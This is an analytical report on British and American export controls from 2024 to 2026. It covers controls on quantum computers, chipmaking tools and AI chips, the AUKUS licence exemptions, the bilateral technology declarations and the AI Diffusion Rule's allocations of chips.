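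The weight this deserves depends mainly on how soon Chinese companies can make good immersion lithography machines. If they are many years away, a complete cutoff now would set China back a long way, and the redesign problem would come late. If they are close, the United States would lose allied goodwill in return for a short delay. The ultimate penalty for a company that defied the rules would be to lose American technology, but Washington could not cripple ASML this way without damaging its own chip industry, because neither Intel nor TSMC's Arizona factory can make leading chips without ASML's machines.

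## Britain's own controls on quantum technology and AI chips, 2024 to 2025

On 1 April 2024 Britain began requiring export licences for several technologies that were not on any international control list. They included quantum computers and their components, some chipmaking tools and materials, and the most powerful AI chips. Russia could block the usual route through the Wassenaar Arrangement, so ministers acted on an understanding with a group of countries they did not name. The United States had not publicly set Britain a deadline like the one the MATCH Act would set for the Netherlands and Japan.

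### Russia's veto

Wassenaar has 42 members, according to the law firm Cooley's client alert *UK Introduces Export Controls for Emerging Technologies* (2024), and its consensus rule gives each of them a veto. In a 2025 commentary on the legal site Mondaq, lawyers wrote that Russia had consistently vetoed additions to its control lists since invading Ukraine in 2022, and that expelling Russia would be difficult. The United States, Britain and other partners have therefore started drafting harmonised controls in what the lawyers call the "Wassenaar Minus One" group. Each government then puts the shared text into its own law, which Russia cannot block.

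Wassenaar still functions, though. At its plenary meeting in December 2025, members agreed by consensus to 40 of the technical experts' recommendations for revising the lists, according to the UK Government. Britain also continues to write Wassenaar's annual changes into its own law. Many of these changes are small. The Export Control Joint Unit's notice to exporters *NTE 2025/13* (2025) describes that spring's batch as "routine technical updates", and much of it consisted of replaced definitions and editorial corrections. Members can evidently maintain the existing lists, but they have much more trouble adding a technology that Russia doesn't want controlled.

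The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) uses a "W" in the margin to mark entries that originate in Wassenaar. The long-standing entry for general-purpose chips has this mark, but the newer entries for AI chips and for the coolers used in quantum computing do not.

### The controls of April 2024

The Department for Business and Trade made the change through a statutory instrument, a form of law that ministers write under powers Parliament has already given them. The department's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) says Britain had "committed to implement" the new controls along with "a number of like-minded countries". The law firm Baker McKenzie's *UK Export Control Joint Unit announces export control amendments* describes the same controls as unilateral. Both descriptions are fair, because Britain had promised its partners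 it would act but no regime obliged it to.

Ministers impose these controls under the Export Control Act 2002, which lets them control goods that could harm the national security of the United Kingdom or of "any other friendly State". A threat to American security alone is therefore a sufficient legal ground for a new British control.

The department held no formal consultation, arguing that the threat was too serious and that no other policy would achieve the same result. Companies had less than three weeks between the announcement on 12 March and the start of the controls. Officials also decided against a full impact assessment because they expected little effect on business, apart from a few quantum companies.

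The controls apply to every destination, so a British company needed a licence to ship to the United States as well as to China. Morrison Foerster's *UK Expands Export Controls to Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies* (2024) noted that at the time there was no general licence allowing companies to ship to friendly countries without a separate application. The law firm also noted that Britain's rules on screening investments for national security refer in places to the export control list, so adding a technology to the list can mean that an investor needs government approval before buying into a company that works on it.

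For quantum computers, the control depends on size and accuracy together. The UK government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* count the machine's physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of a computer's bits, and measure how often a basic operation on two of them goes wrong:

| Working physical qubits | Controlled if the average error is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
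| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The scale slides because errors accumulate. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a calculation of a thousand such operations contains about one error on average, so a small machine is only a concern if it is very accurate. *New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that several governments had adopted identical limits for quantum computers and would not explain the science behind them. Limits this detailed would be unlikely to match unless the governments had worked from a common draft.

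The list also covers supporting equipment and materials for quantum computers, including refrigerators that can stay at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than two days, amplifiers for very faint signals, and silicon with nearly all the unwanted isotopes removed. Britain has its own technology to protect in this area. Oxford Instruments, for example, was making such refrigerators when the controls began.

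The April 2024 entries for chipmaking tools cover certain etching machines, masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and electron microscopes suited to copying a competitor's chip by photographing it layer by layer. One type of etching machine is controlled if it removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Factories need that selectivity to build gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. The know-how for making these transistors is also on the list. The government left out process design kits, the software that factories give their customers to design chips for a particular production line. Controlling those kits would have required licences for the everyday work of British chip designers.

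### The AI chip entry and its revision

The original entry for AI chips, PL9013.a.4, covered "integrated circuits having an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of 600 Gbyte/s or more", counting traffic with other chips but not with volatile memory. To be covered, a chip also needed a total processing performance (TPP) "of 6000 or more", which could come from ordinary digital processors, simpler digital units such as artificial neurons, analogue units, or a combination of them.

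The data-rate test and the figure of 600 came from the first American chip rule. By April 2024 the test was out of date, because BIS had dropped it six months earlier. The countries drafting the shared controls may have settled their text before BIS made that change, but the British government has not explained why it used the test.

Britain revised the entry in 2025. *NTE 2025/06* (O'Connor, 2025) reproduces the March announcement, in which the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) said it would amend the technical limits of a control aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training". The amendment, which ECJU called "administrative", took effect on 20 May. In December, ECJU renumbered the entry 3A501.a.16. It now covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" with a TPP "of 6 000 or more". ECJU presented the December change to this entry as a move from one list to another,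 so the new limits most likely date from May.

The new entry keeps the same threshold but drops the data-rate test and the mention of analogue units. It also changes how to measure bit length, which goes into the TPP score. The old text used the longest number going into or coming out of an operation, while the new one uses only the numbers being multiplied, as the American rule does.

These are larger changes than the word "administrative" suggests, as four chips show. The TPP scores use the manufacturers' published speeds and the current definition of bit length:

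| Chip | TPP | Data rate (gigabytes a second) | British entry, April 2024 | British entry, December 2025 | American entry since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Graphcore Bow | 5,600 | 320 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |

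The H200 is well above every threshold, with a TPP 2.6 times the British limit of 6,000 and 3.3 times the American limit of 4,800. Being on either list means only that the exporter needs a licence. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider applications to sell chips of about this level to China case by case, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

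The H800 is a version of the H100 with a reduced data rate, made for the Chinese market. In its first year, the British entry did not cover the H800, although the chip can do as much AI arithmetic as the H200. The A100 may have been covered at first, but the revised entry does not cover it. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can add up the results in 32 bits. The old British text seemed to require counting outputs, which would double the chip's score to 9,984. Counting only inputs leaves the score at 4,992, which is above the American limit but below the British one.

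The Bow, the only British chip in the table, was outside the British list throughout. Britain also has no equivalent of the American performance density measure.

The new British text illustrates its threshold of 6,000 with two examples, 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first comes to 6,000, but the second comes to 4,800, which is the American threshold. The correct figure would have been 375 trillion. The entry itself clearly sets the limit at 6,000, so the error should not change what exporters need a licence for, but it suggests that the drafters were adapting the American note and missed a number.

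For most sales, the gap between the two thresholds makes little practical difference. A dealer in Britain selling A100s to China would not need a British licence under this entry, but would still need an American one for the re-export. Britain could also require a licence under its military end-use control if it knew that the Chinese armed forces would use the chips.

### How many chips are at stake

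Britain exports few AI chips, because no British factory makes them and British data centres import them to use. The physical exports are probably test units, faulty equipment returned for repair, and some second-hand sales. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, contains 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. If Britain sold the whole machine abroad, the entry would apply to a few thousand chips, while Nvidia sells millions a year.

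The entry probably matters more for chip designs. From the start, the British list also covered the technology for developing or producing these chips. A British company that designs an AI chip above the limit therefore needs a British licence to send the design to a factory in Taiwan. One licensed design could be used to make a hundred thousand chips that never enter Britain. Very few British companies design chips in this class, so the control is mostly a precaution for the future.

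### Model weights

No entry on the British list specifically controls AI model weights. The United States introduced such a control in January 2025, which *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a post on the trade lawyers' blog Cleary Trade Watch, describes as its first on weights. Britain revised its list in May and December 2025 without adding one.

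The weights of a general-purpose chatbot do not fit any of the entries for "technology" on the British control list. The British definition of technology includes information in the form of models and algorithms, but only if it is needed to develop, produce or use particular goods or software, and the list controls it only where an entry refers to it. A specialised model might be controlled, because the list covers software that reconstructs a chip's layout from electron microscope images, and a neural network trained for that job could fall under the entry, including its weights.

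British officials could also use the end-use controls to require a licence for a particular transfer of weights. But a British AI company would generally not need a British licence to send its best model to an ordinary commercial customer in India.

### The American exception for matching controls

In September 2024 BIS adopted its own controls on much the same quantum and chipmaking technologies, and applied them to all destinations, including allies. It also created an exemption, License Exception Implemented Export Controls, for countries that had put equivalent controls into their own law.

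BIS publishes a table showing which countries qualify for the exception for each item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not the relevant microscopes can qualify only for the computers. Britain was in the table from the start because it had adopted its controls five months earlier. An American company can therefore send a listed cryogenic cooler to a quantum laboratory in Oxford without applying for a licence. The laboratory can then send it without an American licence to another country that qualifies for the same item, though it still has to comply with British law.

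The two countries' entries now correspond closely. Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) sets out how Britain renumbered its national entries in December 2025. With the American numbers added, the pattern is easy to see:

| Item | Britain, April 2024 | Britain, December 2025 | United States, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | PL9014.a.1 | 4A506 | 4A906 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | PL9013.a.6 | 3A504 | 3A904 |
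| Electron microscopes for copying chips | PL9013.a.3 | 3B503 | 3B903 |
| Cryogenic wafer probers | PL9013.a.8 | 3B504 | 3B904 |
| Gate-all-around transistor technology | PL9013.d.2 | 3E505 | 3E905 |
| Metal 3D printers | PL9015.a.1 | 2B510 | 2B910 |

A country that qualifies for the exception by matching US controls mostly saves time and paperwork, because BIS said it would presume approval of applications for close allies even where the exception did not apply. That saving can still matter in a research field where laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic constantly exchange parts.

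The exception does not cover AI chips. The United States controls them under a separate entry, 3A090, and uses other criteria to decide which countries can receive them. Britain's own entry for AI chips therefore brought it no benefit under the September rule.

### Similar lists in other countries

Several governments adopted related controls at about the same time. Spain acted in 2023, and France followed in February 2024 with controls on quantum computers and advanced electronic components. The Netherlands and Japan began with chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Japan announced in April 2024 that it would add quantum computers and gate-all-around technology. Canada adopted quantum and chip controls in summer 2024.

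In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission warned that when EU members set controls separately, an exporter could need a licence in one country but not in a neighbouring one. The EU later added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to its common control list with effect from 15 November 2025, Baker McKenzie reported.

That forced a decision on Britain, because the EU list applies directly in Northern Ireland. If Britain had left its national entries as they were, exporters in Northern Ireland would have faced two overlapping sets of controls. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) explained that moving the British entries would keep them aligned with the EU and avoid the duplication. Britain made the move on 16 December, a month after the EU, and also added controls on lithography, deposition and other equipment that the EU had listed. Britain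 now has a practical reason to keep this part of its list close to the EU's as well as to that of the US.

Malaysia's definition of an AI chip is closer to the American one than Britain's is. The thresholds in *Directive Unlisted Category AI Chips* (2025), issued by Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, include performance density and repeat American figures such as 4,800 and 5.92. But exporters there mainly have a duty to notify. From July 2025 they had to give 30 days' notice before shipping such chips if they knew or believed that the buyer might put them to a restricted use, according to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a summary by the local law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The American licence requirement of November 2026 still covers Malaysia, because Washington is worried about chips passing through the country to China, and matching American technical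 thresholds does little to prevent that.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq think that other countries' regimes are "not immune" from American influence, and cite the pressure on the Dutch and Japanese in 2023. For quantum technology, the order of events suggests more cooperation. Spain, France and Britain all published their controls before the United States did, which fits a text that the governments had worked out together. On AI chips, however, Britain followed the American rule, first with a test that BIS had already abandoned and then with BIS's current formula and a higher threshold.

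### The 2025 review and the talks in Beijing

While these lists were changing, ECJU also led two internal reviews, in 2023 and 2024, of whether Britain's export controls were keeping up with new technology. One covered emerging technologies and the other the military end-use control, which Britain had widened in May 2022 to include unlisted goods going to the armed forces, police or security services of embargoed countries, or to anyone acting for them. Because the reviews overlapped so much, officials merged them and finished the work in the summer of 2025.

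The UK Government published some of the conclusions a year later, in its annual report. The National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that had agreed the conclusions, found the system "agile and effective" at managing the risks from emerging technologies. It wanted departments to work together more closely when assessing controlled technologies, and called for "greater international coordination with partners". Exporters affected by the wider military control were to get more guidance, and ECJU began a series of meetings with businesses and research organisations.

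The favourable verdict deserves some caution, since the government was reviewing its own system and published only part of what it found. The call for coordination is more informative. Although it did not specify which partners should coordinate or how, it amounts to an admission that British controls on these technologies do not achieve much alone. For example, a buyer who cannot get a cryogenic cooler from Oxford can try Bluefors, a leading manufacturer based in Finland.

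Better guidance matters because much of the British system depends on exporters asking questions. In 2025 ECJU answered 9,827 enquiries from companies asking whether a particular customer was a concern. In 1,085 cases it had concerns and recommended applying for a licence. Britain deals with many products that fall just below a threshold on the list in this way.

Britain also discusses export controls directly with China. In May 2025 senior ECJU officials met China's Ministry of Commerce in Beijing as part of the Export Control Working Group. The two sides explained their procedures and priorities, and the British raised problems that specifically affected British exporters. The government reported no resulting agreement or change in the controls.

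Washington had set up its own exchange with Beijing on export control enforcement in 2023, so the meeting does not in itself show a split between Britain and the United States. Britain had its own reasons to go, since China and Hong Kong together were its third-largest trading partner and British companies needed to know how both governments would treat their shipments. The government was also willing to criticise China. Early in 2025 it had warned exporters that goods sent to China, Hong Kong or Macau were at higher risk of ending up in Russia. At the Wassenaar plenary that December, which Russia attended as a member, British officials raised China's military support for the war in Ukraine.

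## The AUKUS licence exemptions and other agreements between London and Washington

Since 1 September 2024, approved companies in Britain, Australia and the United States have been able to send one another most defence equipment and know-how without applying for individual licences. The change is part of AUKUS, a defence partnership that the three governments announced in September 2021. The partnership will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and also covers other military technology, including AI and quantum computing. The exemptions give Britain its most favourable treatment under American export law, but they do little for commercial AI chips. London and Washington have also signed broader declarations on technology, but none exempts a company from a licence requirement.

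### Arms rules and dual-use rules

The United States controls arms and dual-use items under separate laws, so AUKUS required two American reforms. The State Department licenses arms under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover everything on the US Munitions List, from missiles to their technical drawings and software. BIS licenses dual-use items, including commercial AI chips such as Nvidia's H200, under the EAR.

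BIS acted first, on 19 April 2024. Britain was already exempt from some dual-use controls, but most missile-related items still needed a licence. The new rule removed almost all licence requirements based on the type of item. According to the law firm Akin Gump's analysis, *BIS Eliminates Almost All EAR Controls for Australia and the United Kingdom* (2024), BIS had never before removed or materially relaxed its missile technology controls for any country. British customers did not have to enrol in anything. The remaining requirements include those for most firearms, instruments of torture and horses exported by sea.

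*Export Control Changes for the AUKUS Partnership*, a joint presentation by Johnson, Heidema and other officials from the three governments, estimates that the rule would remove the need for more than 1,800 licences a year, for goods worth over $7.5 billion. This would save only about 800 hours of paperwork a year, or less than half an hour per licence. Exporters gain more from not having to wait for a decision, which had taken three weeks on average.

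The April rule made almost no difference for AI chips, because BIS already let exporters send them to Britain without a licence. The rule kept the controls that depend on the recipient or the end use, such as the Entity List. It also kept the controls on encryption, which many commercial programs contain, although exporters can often use a licence exception.

Despite AUKUS, the September 2024 US controls on quantum and chipmaking technology applied to Britain too. British buyers avoided the licence requirement only through the exception for countries with equivalent controls.

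### How Britain qualified for the arms exemption

The State Department's reform took longer because it needed a change in the law. Canada had long had exemptions from ITAR licensing, but Congress had restricted the department's power to grant them to other countries. A treaty that Britain and the United States signed in 2007 let some arms move without licences, but its conditions were so complicated that companies rarely used it. Congress changed the law in the annual defence act of December 2023.

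Section 1343 of that act required the State Department to assess whether Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to the American ones, and whether they had given the United States a comparable exemption in return. If they had, the department was required to "immediately exempt" them from licensing. Officials had discretion in judging whether the two countries met these conditions, and considerable control over which items to exclude from the exemption.

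The US State Department published a draft in May 2024. On 16 August it certified that the British system met the test, and Britain's Export Control Joint Unit told exporters the same day in *NTE 2024/18* (2024). The department published the final details four days later in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), an interim rule that took effect on 1 September.

Britain met the test largely with laws it already had. In the joint presentation, the British side called its export control system "mature and comprehensive" and cited the 2002 Act, the 2008 Order and the 2022 widening of the military end-use control. It also cited two newer laws, one that lets ministers block foreign investments on security grounds and another that updated spying offences. Australia had more to do, and passed an act in 2024 creating new export offences.

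The new British measure was an open general licence, which lets an exporter register once and then ship under published conditions without applying each time. Britain brought the licence into force on the same day as the American exemption.

### Who can use the exemption

A transfer qualifies for the American exemption if it passes three tests:

- The goods or information must stay within the physical territory of the three countries.
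- Everyone involved who has access to them must have approval.
- The item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.

Sales large enough to need certification to Congress also still require a licence.

American companies qualify by registering with the State Department. British companies apply through their own government to become "authorised users", and the State Department then vets them too. When a commenter on the draft rule called this second check counterproductive, the department replied that approval by both governments made the vetting comprehensive. Freight forwarders also need the status if their handling of the goods gives them access to them. By December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled.

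One example in the officials' presentation is an American company that has 60 days to bid for a contract to develop a sensor. If it wants to work with a British supplier and both companies have approval, it can send the supplier controlled drawings the same day. Previously it might have spent much of the bidding period waiting for permission.

The exemption also affects how American equipment is shared and used inside Britain, because American arms rules continue to apply after delivery. The Ministry of Defence used to need American paperwork to pass this equipment to another British department or let Australian trainees use it, but for most equipment it no longer does. One large contractor received the technical data it needed within a couple of days of becoming an authorised user.

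For AI, the exemption helps with military software. If the State Department controls a targeting program under the ITAR, an American company can share it with an approved British one, unless the program relates to something on the excluded list. The department first proposed a specific exclusion for source code but dropped it after consultation. The exemption does not apply to a general-purpose chatbot or an H200 chip, because the ITAR does not cover them.

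Britain tied its own licence closely to the American scheme. Under the October 2025 version of the UK government's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), exporters must first complete an enrolment process coordinated with the State Department, so a British company needs American vetting before it can use the licence. The British list of excluded arms defines "classified" as classified by the US government under an American executive order. Britain had already revised the licence in March 2025 "to better align with the US excluded technologies list", according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Notice to exporters 2025/07* (2025).

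### What still needs a licence

Some items are on the excluded list because of international obligations, such as those on long-range missiles, and others because one of the three governments wanted to keep control of them. The list includes launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, classified parts for the F-35 fighter's engine and know-how for manufacturing crewed submarines.

The submarine exclusion is awkward because building submarines together is the main project of AUKUS. One commenter estimated that the planned transfers of manufacturing capability would need about 200 agreements. The State Department replied that the exemption was not the only way to transfer this technology and that it would process such licences faster, with targets of 30 days for applications connected with an agreement between governments and 45 days for the rest.

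Officials said about 80 per cent of existing commercial defence trade, by value, could use the exemption. The State Department later reported that about 18 per cent of relevant requests in a sample period fell outside it because of the excluded list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026). The first figure is by value and the second by number of requests, but both suggest that about a fifth of the trade still needs licences. Actual use could be lower than these figures imply, because eligible companies still have to enrol.

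A more important limit for Britain is that its companies still need American approval to sell American components received under the exemption to a country such as Poland. Several commenters argued that a British licence should be enough, because Washington had just found the British system comparable to its own. The State Department disagreed, saying that comparable controls ensure all three countries can stop illicit transfers, but that a decision to approve an export involves a country's own security and foreign policy interests.

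The same requirement applies when the British company builds the component into a larger product or makes anything using American technical data received under the exemption. A British manufacturer can therefore get American know-how faster, but Washington gains a say over where its product can go. The Dutch, by contrast, regained the licensing decisions on two older ASML machines in September 2024. AUKUS gave Britain no such authority over the onward sale of American arms.

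### Changes since 2024

The first version of the exemption applied only within the three countries, so contractors could not use it to support troops deployed elsewhere. After commenters objected, the US State Department's final rule of 30 December 2025, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), added a separate exemption for certain transfers in support of the three countries' armed forces. The rule also let British government departments take part without appearing on the list of authorised users.

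Britain followed on 8 April 2026, when the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026) announced that exporters could now use the AUKUS open licence to supply any Australian, American or British armed forces, "including when deployed".

The final American rule left the list of excluded technologies unchanged, but the State Department will review it every year for the first five years, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers met in Singapore and backed "expeditious and practical steps to narrow the list of excluded technologies", according to a US Department of War statement. They also announced a joint project to develop payloads for underwater drones. The list still included classified payloads for such drones, so the project might not benefit from the exemption. Squire Patton Boggs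 described the pledge to narrow the list as a political undertaking, and as of 1 June the State Department had not published any changes to it.

### AI chips under the British open licence of June 2026

British exporters of AI chips can probably use a different open licence, which Britain issued unilaterally and outside AUKUS. ECJU created it on 25 June 2026 by combining two older licences, one for the EU and one for the United States and several other close partners. ECJU also added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories, because it had consistently approved exports to them.

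An exporter registers once, quotes its licence number on customs declarations and keeps records for four years. It does not need to be an AUKUS authorised user. ECJU expects to receive over 500 fewer individual applications a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026). That is about 3 per cent of the number it received in 2025.

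The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) covers everything in Annex I, the main British dual-use list, with some exclusions. Annex I has included AI chips and computers that contain them since ECJU moved their entries there in December 2025.

The licence excludes a few items by name, none of them AI chips. It also excludes everything in Annex IIg, a list of especially sensitive goods, mostly related to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. ECJU announced no additions to Annex IIg when it moved the chip entries, so AI chips very probably fall within the open licence. The older licence for the United States also covered most of Annex I, so the change for American customers probably came when the chip entries moved in December 2025 rather than with the new licence.

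The two countries' rules now differ in places, as the example of a British dealer selling Nvidia H200s shows. The table assumes that AI chips do fall within the open licence, that the buyer is a locally owned company and that nobody suspects a prohibited use:

| Destination | British permission | American re-export licence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Open licence | Not needed |
| South Korea | Open licence | Not needed |
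| Taiwan | Individual licence | Not needed |
| Singapore | Open licence | Needed since November 2026 |
| China | Individual licence | Needed |

Britain and the United States disagree most clearly over Singapore. Britain decided in June 2026 that it was a low-risk destination for dual-use goods in general, and five months later BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going there. An exporter cannot use the British licence if it knows that the chips will travel on, unprocessed, to a country outside the permitted list, unless another licence covers the whole journey. But the exporter judges this itself, and no official reviews the sale beforehand. In practice the American requirement still applies to the H200s, so the British decision does not let exporters avoid it.

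A British designer could probably also use the open licence to send chip design files to a factory in South Korea, but not to TSMC in Taiwan.

### The Atlantic Declaration

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Biden announced the Atlantic Declaration on 8 June 2023. It sets out a programme of economic cooperation, and one of its five parts deals with protecting technology.

*The Atlantic Declaration*, as published by the UK government, says the two governments "intend to take concrete steps to update and more closely align" their tools, including export controls and investment screening. They "will work together" so that the two systems complement each other, and "will advance work and bilateral consultations in the coming months". Britain made the most specific promise on export controls, saying it would consult later in 2023 on updating its regime. The United States made no matching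 commitment to change its dual-use rules or to consult Britain before doing so.

The Declaration is not binding. It contains no procedure for settling disputes and no consequence for failing to act, and the British government published it as a policy paper. Senior officials were to meet twice a year. When they met in May 2024, they "reviewed progress" on export controls among other subjects, according to the White House (2024). Britain had also promised a consultation, but officials were still describing one on emerging technologies as a plan in the AUKUS presentation, which they gave after November 2024.

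Britain would probably have introduced its national controls on quantum technology and chips without the Declaration, since Spain and France adopted similar quantum controls without signing anything like it. The Declaration may still have had some influence. Its signatories agreed that the multilateral system was struggling and that "creative solutions are necessary", and Britain introduced its controls ten months later.

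### The Technology Prosperity Deal and Pax Silica

British and American ministers signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It is a memorandum of understanding, which records the two sides' intentions without creating legal obligations. It covers AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear power, and includes cooperation between the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests advanced AI models, and its American counterpart. It did not change either country's licensing rules.

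The text also made the deal's operation depend on progress with a wider trade agreement. In December 2025, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal, halting cooperation on AI and national security, because American officials were unhappy with the trade talks. The disagreements in those talks, over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services, had little to do with either subject. The British government said it remained committed to the deal and hoped to resume the work.

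Pax Silica is an American initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Britain signed the declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, together with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February. The Netherlands, the most important country for lithography machines, attended the December meeting but did not sign that day.

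The Pax Silica declaration expresses shared aims, including keeping sensitive technology away from countries of concern, and leaves each government to apply its own export law. Signing it did not exempt countries from American chip controls. Singapore was among the first signatories, and BIS still extended the chip licence requirement to it eleven months later.

### What makes an exemption binding

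The pledge that led to the AUKUS exemption was at first no more binding than the others. In the Atlantic Declaration, the two governments referred to an American "proposal to Congress" to modernise export law for the AUKUS countries. Congress then made this a legal duty, which the State Department implemented through a regulation with a defined scope. A company can check whether it qualifies and ship without seeking approval. If an official objects, the company can rely on the regulation, as it could not on a declaration.

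A published rule is also harder to change quietly than a political understanding. To withdraw the exemption for a whole class of items, the State Department would have to amend its regulations and publish the new text. Congress would have to amend the statute to end the duty that those regulations implement. Washington could, however, suspend the Technology Prosperity Deal without any legal procedure.

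This protection is limited because the exemption binds American officials under American law but is not a treaty obligation to Britain. The State Department treats arms regulations as a foreign affairs function, so it can change them without first consulting the public. The British minister can similarly vary or withdraw the AUKUS open licence at any time.

The exemption is also limited in scope. When Washington refused Britain an exemption from its June 2026 order on models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, the AUKUS arms rules did not help because the order rested on the Commerce Department's powers. The dual-use reform of April 2024 did not help either, because it had removed existing licence requirements for listed items but left BIS able to impose a new one on a particular company.

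## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required an American licence for advanced AI chips going to any country. The rule exempted most sales to Britain and 17 other allies and partners, limited sales to most other countries, and kept the existing presumption of refusal for embargoed ones. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May, so Britain's favoured status never made much practical difference.

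### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, focused on large numbers of advanced chips going to any country, whereas earlier American controls were meant to keep even small numbers out of particular countries. BIS reasoned that training a leading model takes a large cluster of chips, and that Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It saw some risk of theft or diversion even in an ally with good export controls. But it also thought American companies would need big data centres abroad to keep their lead, so it tried to influence where they built them.

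| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Britain and 17 others | No licence and no limit on quantity, if the buyer gives certain undertakings | No licence, if storage is secure |
| Middle | About 120 countries | Approval presumed up to a national allocation, then refusal | Refusal presumed for local companies |
| Embargoed | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |

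The other favoured destinations were ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The figure of about 120 for the middle group comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. A company's group depended on where it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, as well as on where it wanted the chips.

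### What the allocations allowed

BIS expressed the limits in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips in question. Dividing by the H100's score of about 15,800 turns them into numbers of chips:

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
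| National allocation with security assurances from the government | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Fifty thousand H100s would have been enough for about nine supercomputers the size of Isambard-AI in Bristol. That was not many by the standards of the leading AI companies. Elon Musk's xAI installed about 100,000 in one Memphis data centre in 2024.

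Chips could enter a country by two routes that did not count towards its national allocation, although news reports often described the allocation as a cap on the whole country. Small orders did not count because they needed no licence, and BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed. Companies that passed a security review could become "validated end users", with separate and much larger allowances. BIS set these allowances so that an approved company's cluster in a middle-group country would be about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. A country with three approved companies could therefore have held almost a million H100s by 2027.

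Approval came in two forms. National approval, open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, covered data centres in a single country. Universal approval, open only to companies from the United States and the favoured countries, let them build anywhere outside the embargoed group, but it also controlled how they spread their computing power:

- At most 25 per cent could be outside the United States and the favoured countries.
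- At most 7 per cent could be in any one country outside that group.
- American companies also had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States.

The 25 and 7 per cent limits would have kept most of the large cloud companies' chips in countries that the US government trusted. The 50 per cent rule would have stopped an American company from moving most of its computing abroad, even to allies such as Britain or Norway.

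### A British cloud company at home and in Poland

A British-owned cloud company buying 40,000 H100s for a data centre in Wales would not have needed a licence, but it would have had to sign a certificate for its supplier. According to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the regulatory text in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, the company would have had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone from outside the favoured group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to companies from outside that group for training the most advanced closed models. The supplier would have sent the certificate to BIS because the order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

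The second promise would have restricted the company's business in Britain. A Polish or Indian AI developer could have rented the Welsh chips to run a model or train a smaller one, but it would have needed American permission to train a leading model on them. British law had no such restriction.

If the company then wanted to build in Poland, a middle-group country, it had several options:

| Route | Most H100s in Poland | Main conditions |
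|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year | The limit covers the company's small orders in all countries combined |
| Universal approval | About 3,000 | One approval for many countries, but Poland can hold only 7 per cent of the company's chips |
| National approval | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 | Separate approval for Poland, a list of customers, and possibly assurances from the Polish government |
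| Individual licence | No clear limit | A separate application, with a purchase order, for each sale |

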